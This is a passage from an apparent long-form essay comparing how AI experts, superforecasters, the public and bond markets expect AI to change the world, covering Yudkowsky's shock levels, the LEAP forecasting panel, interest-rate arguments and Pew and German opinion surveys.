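| Psychic powers | 20% | 1% |
| Perpetual motion | 20% | 1% |
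| Expected number of technologies | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Number above 50% | 0 | 1 |

On average, the ignorant person and the knowledgeable one expect the same amount of radical technology. But if each describes a single future that includes only what they think is more likely than not, the ignorant person describes a world with nothing new and the knowledgeable one describes a world with molecular manufacturing. They then look like an SL0 and an SL3. De Blanc made an exception for SL4, which concerns the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than the sum of many.

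If de Blanc is right, an outsider who describes an ordinary future may just have no particular surprise in mind, rather than being confident that the future will be ordinary. Asking about the chance of *some* enormous change could get a very different answer from asking what the world will look like, which matters for anyone comparing expert and public forecasts.

Commenters disputed the puzzle's assumptions. One pointed out that a person can rationally expect to grow more comfortable with something. Someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can expect to be less afraid by the end, though the cliff is just as high. This defends the scale as a measure of emotion, but it is awkward for insiders, because someone who has talked about superintelligence for twenty years may be calm about it only from practice.

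Another commenter asked who considers the higher levels more correct. If Alice is at SL4 and Bob is at SL0, each thinks the other improves by moving closer to their own level. People move in both directions, so the movement alone cannot show who is right. The best reply on Alice's behalf is that she may know things Bob doesn't, and if so, she can reasonably predict that he will change his mind when he learns them. That may well be true of AI, but Alice has to show it by presenting what she knows, since her position on the scale is not additional evidence.

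### What has become ordinary

Some of the examples from 1999 are no longer shocking. Shops sell virtual reality headsets, and few people find living to a hundred alarming as a technological prospect. Doctors now treat sickle-cell disease by editing patients' genes, although this is more modest than the genetic engineering Yudkowsky had in mind at SL2.

AI has upset the order of the levels, because ordinary people got a large part of SL3 while most of SL2 was still science fiction. Yudkowsky put human-level AI at SL3, two levels above virtual reality and one above immortality. Today's systems are not human-level at everything, but they are much closer to it than medicine is to immortality.

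They also got it without passing through the levels in between. SL0 means comfort with the technology in daily use, so what it covers changes as that technology does. This favours Danny Hillis's view that people would get used to the changes. But a person can use a chatbot every day and still find superintelligence or the Singularity absurd or horrifying.

### A better future that offends everyone

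In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) made an argument that removes some of the insiders' advantage. He asked readers to imagine bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but some of it would also amaze, disgust and frighten him. People today forget this because they see their own customs as normal and earlier ones as strange, such as setting a cat on fire for entertainment in the sixteenth century.

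By the same reasoning, a future "eutopia", a place that is really good, should scare people from the present *because* it is better. He thinks writers of utopias tend to miss this and make their perfect societies dull by trying to make them comforting.

Yudkowsky tested the idea on himself by inventing a fictional world meant to offend him, filled with arguably good ideas that he disliked. He loved that science was public knowledge, so in this world people hid the textbooks, and discussing science in public was as rude as giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, the world appealed to him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look safe and sane. He began to think textbooks might really take the fun out of science.

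This was one man's experience with his own story, and he suspected that such a world might be a trap for the person it suited so well. The Franklin example also has a weakness, because people today judge the eighteenth century by today's values and so find that things have improved. Franklin might have called some of the same changes decay, which would put him and a modern reader in the position of Bob and Alice.

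Yudkowsky called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs, and noted that the great majority of possible changes would make things worse. An outsider's horror at a proposed future and an insider's enthusiasm for it are therefore both reasons to examine it more closely.

The essay also shows that the scale leaves out political and economic institutions. Its levels up to SL3 consist mostly of technologies, and a person can be calm about nanotechnology and uploaded minds while still assuming there will be elections and shareholders. Yudkowsky had been comfortable with the end of life as we know it since at least 1999. Yet when his invented world made him doubt peace, democracy and market economies, he broke off and wrote that he had better not finish the sentence.

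## How much change experts, the public and investors expect

To measure how insiders' and outsiders' expectations differ, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions about the same dates, because Yudkowsky's scale does not measure what people expect to happen. They then have to wait to see which group was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Bond prices give some indirect evidence of investors' expectations, which are harder to observe.

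### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty "superforecasters" and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. Most of these 60 had finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

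The experts and the insiders are slightly different groups. Some of the experts are eminent economists who do not specialise in AI. Of those invited, 18% worked at a leading AI company, but only 8% of those who responded did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed.

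The public sample is unusual too. The institute recruited mostly people who had already stuck with its demanding projects for several weeks. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, while the pollster Pew Research Center aims for ten to fifteen. They read background figures before answering and wrote out their reasons. Weighting can make such a group match the country's ages, incomes and politics, but its members will still have thought harder about AI than most people have. Murphy and colleagues found no consistent difference in expected progress between members of the public who had forecast well in other studies and those who had forecast badly.

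Each question has written rules for settling it, such as using the highest score any AI has achieved on a named test by a given date. The institute awards prizes for accuracy using scoring rules that reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If you think an event is 70% likely and say so, your expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you say 100% instead, it rises to 0.30. Some questions will have no outside data, so the institute plans to settle them by polling the panel.

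### What they expected in 2025

Across the first three surveys, or "waves", the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases. It implied more in 21%, and in the rest there was no clear difference. Three of the forecasts for 2030 show the typical size of the gap:

| | Level before the forecasts | Experts' median for 2030 | Public's median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
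| US work hours in which people use generative AI | about 4% | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 19% | 75% | 50% |

FrontierMath is a set of problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

Despite these gaps, the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. Experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them expected people to use AI in 9% of work hours or less by 2030, which is below the public's median, and another quarter expected 30% or more. Computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers gave similar answers on average, so profession explains little of this disagreement.

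The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts, superforecasters and the public largely agreed on one question, which was how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The respondents to the survey that included this question were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

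The biggest gap was among insiders. The heads of the leading AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel rejected this. Someone who knows only the company heads' forecasts will therefore overestimate the gap between public and expert opinion.

### A misreported result

The first version of the paper wrongly reported that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which was the most quotable finding of the first wave. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

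However, the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The answers are forecasts of a vote, which can differ a lot from the probability of each scenario. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. She should then expect an average share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, which is more than double the chance she gives to rapid progress.

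After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction cannot show how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and others probably misread it too.

The scenarios also had no option for people who expected much less progress than the slow one described. That scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. With no lower option, "slow" covered everything from stagnation to considerable progress. The error affects one of the 18 questions, and the comparisons between experts and the public do not depend on it.

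### How forecasts changed by spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute repeated a question from the first wave, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale. The forecaster Nate Silver devised this scale by analogy with the one for earthquakes. It is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents several times the impact of the level below:

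- Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the video recorder.
- Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards.
- Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity or the car.
- Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the printing press.
- Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

Each person spread 100% across the levels, which gives an average level for that person. Among people who answered both times, the averages moved like this:

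| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. But all three changes are small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

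An average of about 8 also doesn't show how much weight experts put on extreme outcomes. They gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Transformative AI would rank at level 9 or above, so the experts gave it about a one-in-three chance by 2040. This agrees with Peter de Blanc's point about shock levels. Most of these experts would describe the single most likely future as a change like electricity, but they also take seriously the chance of something much bigger.

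The institute also asked about time horizons, a measure from the organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, which LEAP set at 80%. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

These dates fit badly with the same groups' short-term forecasts. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the public expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, which is one doubling in eight months. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes another 1.4 doublings, yet the public expected that to take more than ten years. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but thought the 1.2 doublings from there to 8 hours would take at least three more years. Each figure is the median of a separate set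 of answers, so perhaps few individuals held both views, but both groups' medians imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026.

The institute counted a system as AGI only if it could outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times what the people cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, 21 years later than Kurzweil's date for AI that can match people at everything.

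### Rapid AI, modest consequences

In later waves, the institute asked panellists to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030 and forecast the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, from May and June. It asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the public only 35%. The public therefore expected less from AI even when the change in question was a disaster. (Whether people think AI will be good for them overall is a separate matter.)

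The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, from June and July 2026. Panellists had to imagine that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades. The median expert also expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 now to 95 in 2100, whereas Kurzweil promised immortality from roughly the same technology. If AI progressed slowly, the life expectancy forecast was 85.

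The experts' reasons were mostly about institutions and poverty. Many doubted that new drugs would quickly reduce deaths from malaria or tuberculosis, because weak health systems already cause so many of those deaths. The median expert gave a 10% chance to annual growth of 10% or more in advanced economies, which would double their size about every seven years. But the central forecast is an economy that people today would recognise, even with machines that surpass people at nearly everything. The experts may have good reasons for this forecast, or they may have changed one assumption about the future and left the others as they were.

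### A survey in which the public expects AGI sooner

LEAP suggests that the public expects slower progress than experts. The Sentience Institute seems to have found the opposite in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of a nationally representative sample of American adults. In 2023, the median respondent expected AGI in about two years and superintelligence in about five. Few experts expected either so soon.

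One likely explanation is that people give the same words very different meanings. Someone who has just started using a chatbot that can discuss any subject may take AGI to mean a slightly better chatbot. About one in five respondents to the same survey believed some AI systems were already sentient. LEAP's questions leave less room for interpretation because they are about hours of work, shares of taxi rides and scores on a test.

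The question format may also affect the answers. People without a settled view tend to give small round numbers when asked how many years away something is. LEAP's panellists see past trends before they answer, which encourages them to start from the present level and adjust. This probably makes their forecasts more cautious as well as better informed.

The samples also differ in how closely people follow AI, but this seems unlikely to explain the conflict alone, since people who follow AI closely have no obvious reason to expect slower progress than people who ignore it. The two results are compatible if much of the public thinks AGI is close but will not change very much. The expectation gap is then more about the size of the change than the date AGI is announced. Asking people only for a date could miss the gap entirely or get its direction wrong.

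### Who has been right so far

By December 2026, AI had overtaken most forecasts of its abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd is on the LEAP panel and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so one might expect him to find that bold forecasts did well. But he also scored his own forecasts and found that most of his misses had predicted slower progress than occurred.

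The clearest case is FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%, and the public's was 50%. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by that date, and most of them expected it years later than it happened.

Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a fourth wave, designed to find out whether panellists expected AI to speed up its own development. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above every group's average, but AI had reached 53% a year before that date.

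Forecasts of AI progress missed most dramatically in mathematical research. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November, and by then AI had settled hundreds of other open problems. The panel had given a 10% chance that AI would solve any Millennium problem by the end of 2027. AI researchers in general were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

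Murphy and colleagues found that panellists who gave high odds often cited the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had predicted that his company, working with mathematicians, would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by about the middle of 2026, and it later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. Panellists who gave low odds tended to ignore his prediction or dismiss it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems. The DeepMind prediction turned out to be the better guide to the date, although a rival company got the result.

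A single surprise is weak evidence against the panel, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Nearly all its misses about AI's abilities were in the same direction, which is stronger evidence. But those misses are not independent. The same general speed-up drove the scores in both mathematics and programming, so the panel may have made one large mistake that affected several forecasts.

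METR publishes time horizons at two success rates, so they need more care. At 80%, the rate LEAP asked about, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May 2026. That was about as far as the panel expected AI to get by the end of the year, and the survey had not yet closed. In October Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by December was on course. In November METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so this result does not show that AI has passed LEAP's eight-hour mark, but it does make the public's date of 2037 look much too late.

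Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Use of AI at work grew only a little faster than they expected, reaching 5.7% at the end of 2025 instead of about 4%. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July.

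The company leaders did better in Todd's comparison than their reputation would suggest. He suggests that anyone who heard them predict something within six months, and assumed it would take six to eighteen, would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that many readers thought absurdly fast, was also close, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. One exception was Elon Musk's statement in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which it did not.

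An older set of forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted short- and long-term events and tried to persuade one another. The institute scored the short-term forecasts in 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025, for example, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

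The two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament as a whole, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. They start from how often similar things have happened and adjust cautiously. This usually works well in politics, and whenever the world changes slowly, but it fails when a trend is exponential. Todd describes making a related mistake. Early gains on many tests look too small to matter, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

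The tournament did not settle who is right about the risk of extinction, because people who gave high odds of catastrophe were no more accurate in their short-term forecasts than people who gave low odds. The superforecasters may also soon lose their special status. Several AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on a standing test of forecasting skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

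### What interest rates imply

Some economists treat the behaviour of bond investors as a more serious forecast than the answers of a panel, because investors can lose a lot of money by being wrong and panel members lose little. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of an essay they wrote in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected paradise or extinction.

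Imagine someone who can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year. She will lend only if the interest makes up for waiting, for the fact that an extra dollar will matter less if she is richer next year, and for the chance that she won't be alive to spend it. Economists add these together:

r = ρ + γg + δ

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the return people demand for waiting a year if nothing else changes.
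- g is the yearly growth in what people consume.
- γ (gamma) is how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it matters a quarter as much.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.

The term γg follows from the definition of γ. When consumption grows by g per cent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ times g per cent, and interest has to make up the loss. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives these rates:

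| What people expect | Growth (g) | Extinction risk (δ) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| LEAP experts' forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a high risk of extinction | 2% | 10% | 13% |

If γ is 2, the rate is 5% for ordinary growth and 61% for explosive growth.

The yield on a long-term bond is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the bond's life. If everyone knew that growth would stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 30% for the next twenty, then with γ at 1, a thirty-year bond should already yield about (10 × 3% + 20 × 31%) ÷ 30, or nearly 22% a year. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5%.

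If investors gave explosive growth even a one-in-ten chance in a particular year, the interest rate for that year would rise from 3% to about 5.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that higher forecasts of long-run growth tend to go with higher long-term real rates. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within the next few decades.

Interest rates are much better evidence of hopes of explosive growth than of fears of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 2% chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a lower bar than extinction. That is less than 0.1% a year. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction at 25% within the next few decades. Spread over thirty years, even this adds only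 about one percentage point to the interest rate. Government borrowing, ageing populations and demand for safe assets can all move rates by that much, so investors could be quite frightened of AI without anyone being able to tell from bond yields.

### What bond traders did when new models came out

Interest rate levels have many causes, so economists have also looked at sudden changes. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields should have risen if each release had persuaded traders that explosive growth was closer, but on average they fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds.

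Under the formula, a fall in r suggests that investors lowered their forecast of growth or their estimate of the risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that a release might have made both catastrophe and an economy of abundance look less likely, which could happen if traders had feared or hoped for more than the new model delivered. But there were few releases, other news arrives over a period of weeks, and traders respond only to the part of a release they did not expect. The study is good evidence that investors did not treat these models as the start of an economic explosion, but weaker evidence about what they did think. It also ends before the major mathematical results of 2026.

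Economists' forecasts are roughly in line with the bond market. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth in the United States, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts. If AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the forecast rises to around 4%. With γ at 1, those figures imply real interest rates of about 3.5% and 5%. Investors therefore do not seem to expect much less growth than the typical expert does, and they disagree mainly with the insiders who expect growth to explode.

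### Can the market be wrong?

Investors who foresee extinction have little reason to bet on it, since nobody would be left to pay them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that such investors could still profit if other investors become alarmed beforehand and yields rise. But they would have to be right about other investors' fear as well as about AI. A trader who bets against long-term bonds may also go bankrupt years before a correct forecast comes true.

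Another objection is that the formula treats the economy as one average person, although consumption may not grow for everyone. With the same values for ρ and γ, a worker who expects AI to take her job and her consumption to fall by 5% a year would be willing to lend at 1% − 5% = −4%, because she will need the money more later. If many people expect this, their saving pushes interest rates down even while total output grows rapidly. Low rates could therefore reflect fear of a very unequal future as easily as an expectation that little will change.

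The formula also relies on the continuity assumption, because it only works if borrowers repay in money that still has value. If investors doubted this, they would demand higher rates on thirty-year loans or spend their money now. Low rates therefore suggest that bondholders expect property and the state to survive, or that they have not considered the alternative.

Investors might also be making the same mistake as the superforecasters. American share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, when Covid was already spreading outside China, and then fell by a third in five weeks. Prices reflect what investors have noticed and are willing to bet on, and an exponential trend is easy to miss early on. Anyone confident that investors have missed one here can act on that by borrowing for thirty years at today's fixed rates, which will look extremely cheap if growth reaches 30%.

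## Whether experts and the public think AI will be good for them

AI experts are much more likely than the public to think AI will benefit them. The best measure of this gap is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compares answers to the same questions from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. Of the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% thought it would harm them. Of the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm, and the other third weren't sure.

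Both groups also said what effect they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report, gives the share who expected a positive effect in each area:

| Effect on | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
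| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
| News | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

Among the experts, 61% expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public. More than half of each group expected it to harm the news. The experts' optimism about AI in other areas is therefore probably not just a result of their being optimistic people.

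Many of the people who didn't expect AI to be good for the country weren't hostile to it either. When asked about the country as a whole, 35% of the public expected a negative effect, 33% expected good and bad in equal measure, and 16% didn't know.

The public was more likely than the experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country (64% compared with 39%). But the experts were more pessimistic about some occupations. For example, 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

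Americans have become a little more pessimistic about AI since then. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that by June 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Most of that rise came before the 2024 survey, except among adults under 30, whose concern is still rising.

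AI makes people uneasy even in medicine, the area where the public was most hopeful in 2024. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% are uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% are comfortable. These newer surveys covered only the public, so we can't tell from them whether experts have become gloomier too.

### Who counts as an expert

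Nobody keeps a list of AI experts, so Pew Research Center made one from the speakers and authors at 21 conferences. These included research meetings such as NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as well as trade shows and a few conferences on fairness, ethics or government. Pew emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% completed the survey. The first invitations got so few answers that Pew rewrote them and later offered a $25 gift card. Because nobody knows the makeup of the whole profession, Pew could not weight the answers to match it, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

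Part of the gap between the experts and the public reflects the high share of men among the experts surveyed. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, that figure would have been about 50%, and the gap would have been about 33 points instead of 39. But female experts were still three times as likely to be positive as women in the general public, of whom 12% were.

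Choosing different experts can change the results much more. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts around the world about AI's effects by 2040 and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. The center calls its canvass of experts non-scientific. Of these experts, 70% expected AI to make wealth inequality worse, compared with 37% of the public. The experts were also more pessimistic about privacy and elections, but less worried about jobs.

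The largest survey of researchers supports at least the direction of Pew's result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people in 92 countries who had recently published AI papers. Of these researchers, 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The response rate among researchers was under 8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection.

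They also describe a study by Bao and colleagues that distinguishes being hopeful about AI from being unworried about it. Among 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Only 21% of the scientists were plainly positive. Many experts share the public's fears but differ in the benefits they hope for.

### Expecting less change and more harm

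The public fears AI more than experts do, even though the public in the LEAP surveys expected slower progress. These views are consistent, because a technology doesn't have to be very powerful to harm someone. A cashier who thinks AI will replace her within ten years and otherwise change very little has better reason to dread it than a researcher who expects it to cure cancer and double economic growth.

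Pew found that only 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts. Most of the public therefore did not expect the main benefit that experts had in mind. But more than half of the public were highly concerned about lost jobs and about people becoming less connected to each other, and 35% thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans, compared with 20% of experts.

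That last result seems to contradict LEAP, in which the median expert thought a deadly or very expensive AI disaster by 2050 much more likely than the median member of the public did. But the questions were very different. LEAP defined the disaster by deaths and dollars. Pew left "major harm" undefined, so respondents could have taken it to include mass unemployment or a generation that never learns to think for itself. LEAP's experts also included many policy researchers, and people who work on AI's risks may be more likely to foresee disasters.

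A German study measured expectations and values together. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The journal AI & Society published the peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), in April 2026. Each person judged 15 statements from a list of 71 about the next ten years, such as that AI will create many jobs or that it will consider humans a threat. The average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100, were:

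| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | +25 | +13 |
| How risky it is for me | +19 | +35 |
| How useful it would be | +15 | −5 |
| How good or bad it would be overall | −4 | −20 |

The public thought the developments were less likely, riskier and less useful than experts did. Even the experts' overall rating was slightly negative, probably because some of the statements described disasters. However, the public thought it more likely than experts did that AI would make people lonely, escape human control or destroy humanity, while experts thought it more likely that AI would improve people's health.

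Experts who thought the developments were more likely also tended to like them better (a correlation of 0.39), but the public showed almost no such tendency (0.04). If the same holds elsewhere, persuading outsiders that AI will be powerful would do little to make them welcome it.

Brauner and colleagues also worked out how people combine risk and usefulness into an overall judgement. The formulas that fit best were:

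- Experts: overall = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × usefulness
- Public: overall = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × usefulness

In their overall judgments of AI, the experts gave usefulness about three times as much weight as risk, and the public gave it about twice as much. This difference explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' average judgments, although Petrova (2026) emphasized it in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, a news report on the study. Putting the public's ratings for risk (35) and usefulness (−5) into the experts' formula gives −10 − 0.20 × 35 + 0.62 × (−5), or about −20, and the public's own formula gives the same result. The groups judge AI differently because they see different risks and benefits. This finding rests on only 119 experts, some of whom the researchers already knew, and on answers that Petrova dates to early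 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

### Does the public know too little?

Many AI researchers think the public sees more risk in AI because people don't understand it. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation on the survey of 4,260 researchers, found that they tend to explain public distrust of AI this way, a view known as the "deficit model" of the public. Asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, 5.4% of researchers named the public's poor understanding of it, and only 3.4% named an existential catastrophe. Researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say the public worries too much.

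Some evidence supports their view. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action* reports that 56% of people who have never used AI see it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who use it every week. The University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* describes a similar pattern in Germany, where 37% of non-users and 13% of users see generative AI as a threat.

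But people who dislike AI have a reason not to use it, so the dislike may come first. US surveys provide a rough check. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. If use reduced the sense of risk by 30 points, as the first pair of figures would suggest, that 16-point rise should have lowered the national figure by about five points. Instead, the share of Americans who expected a negative effect rose by about five points, from 35% to 40%. (Pew had changed the question slightly, from the effect on the country to the effect on society.) Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, and they are also more pessimistic about its effect on society.

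The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI makes people more worried about it. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. They also cite work in which greater technical competence went with more trust.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) tests the deficit model in another way. The survey, run with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, asked 3,513 UK residents in November 2024 about particular uses of AI instead of AI in general. Their answers varied sensibly with the use. According to a summary by ITI (2025), a British association of translators, AI for detecting cancer was among the most popular uses, yet 64% worried that professionals would rely on it too much and stop using their own judgement. In the previous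 survey, people thought the benefits outweighed their concerns for five of six technologies. They now think so for only three, because concern has grown while the perceived benefits have stayed about the same.

Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the report, told Communications of the ACM in *What Do You Think About AI?* that people's nuanced views do not depend on technical knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how a neural network works can still reasonably object to a computer deciding who gets welfare payments. Only 18% of the sample had heard that AI might be used in this way, but telling the others seems unlikely to reassure them.

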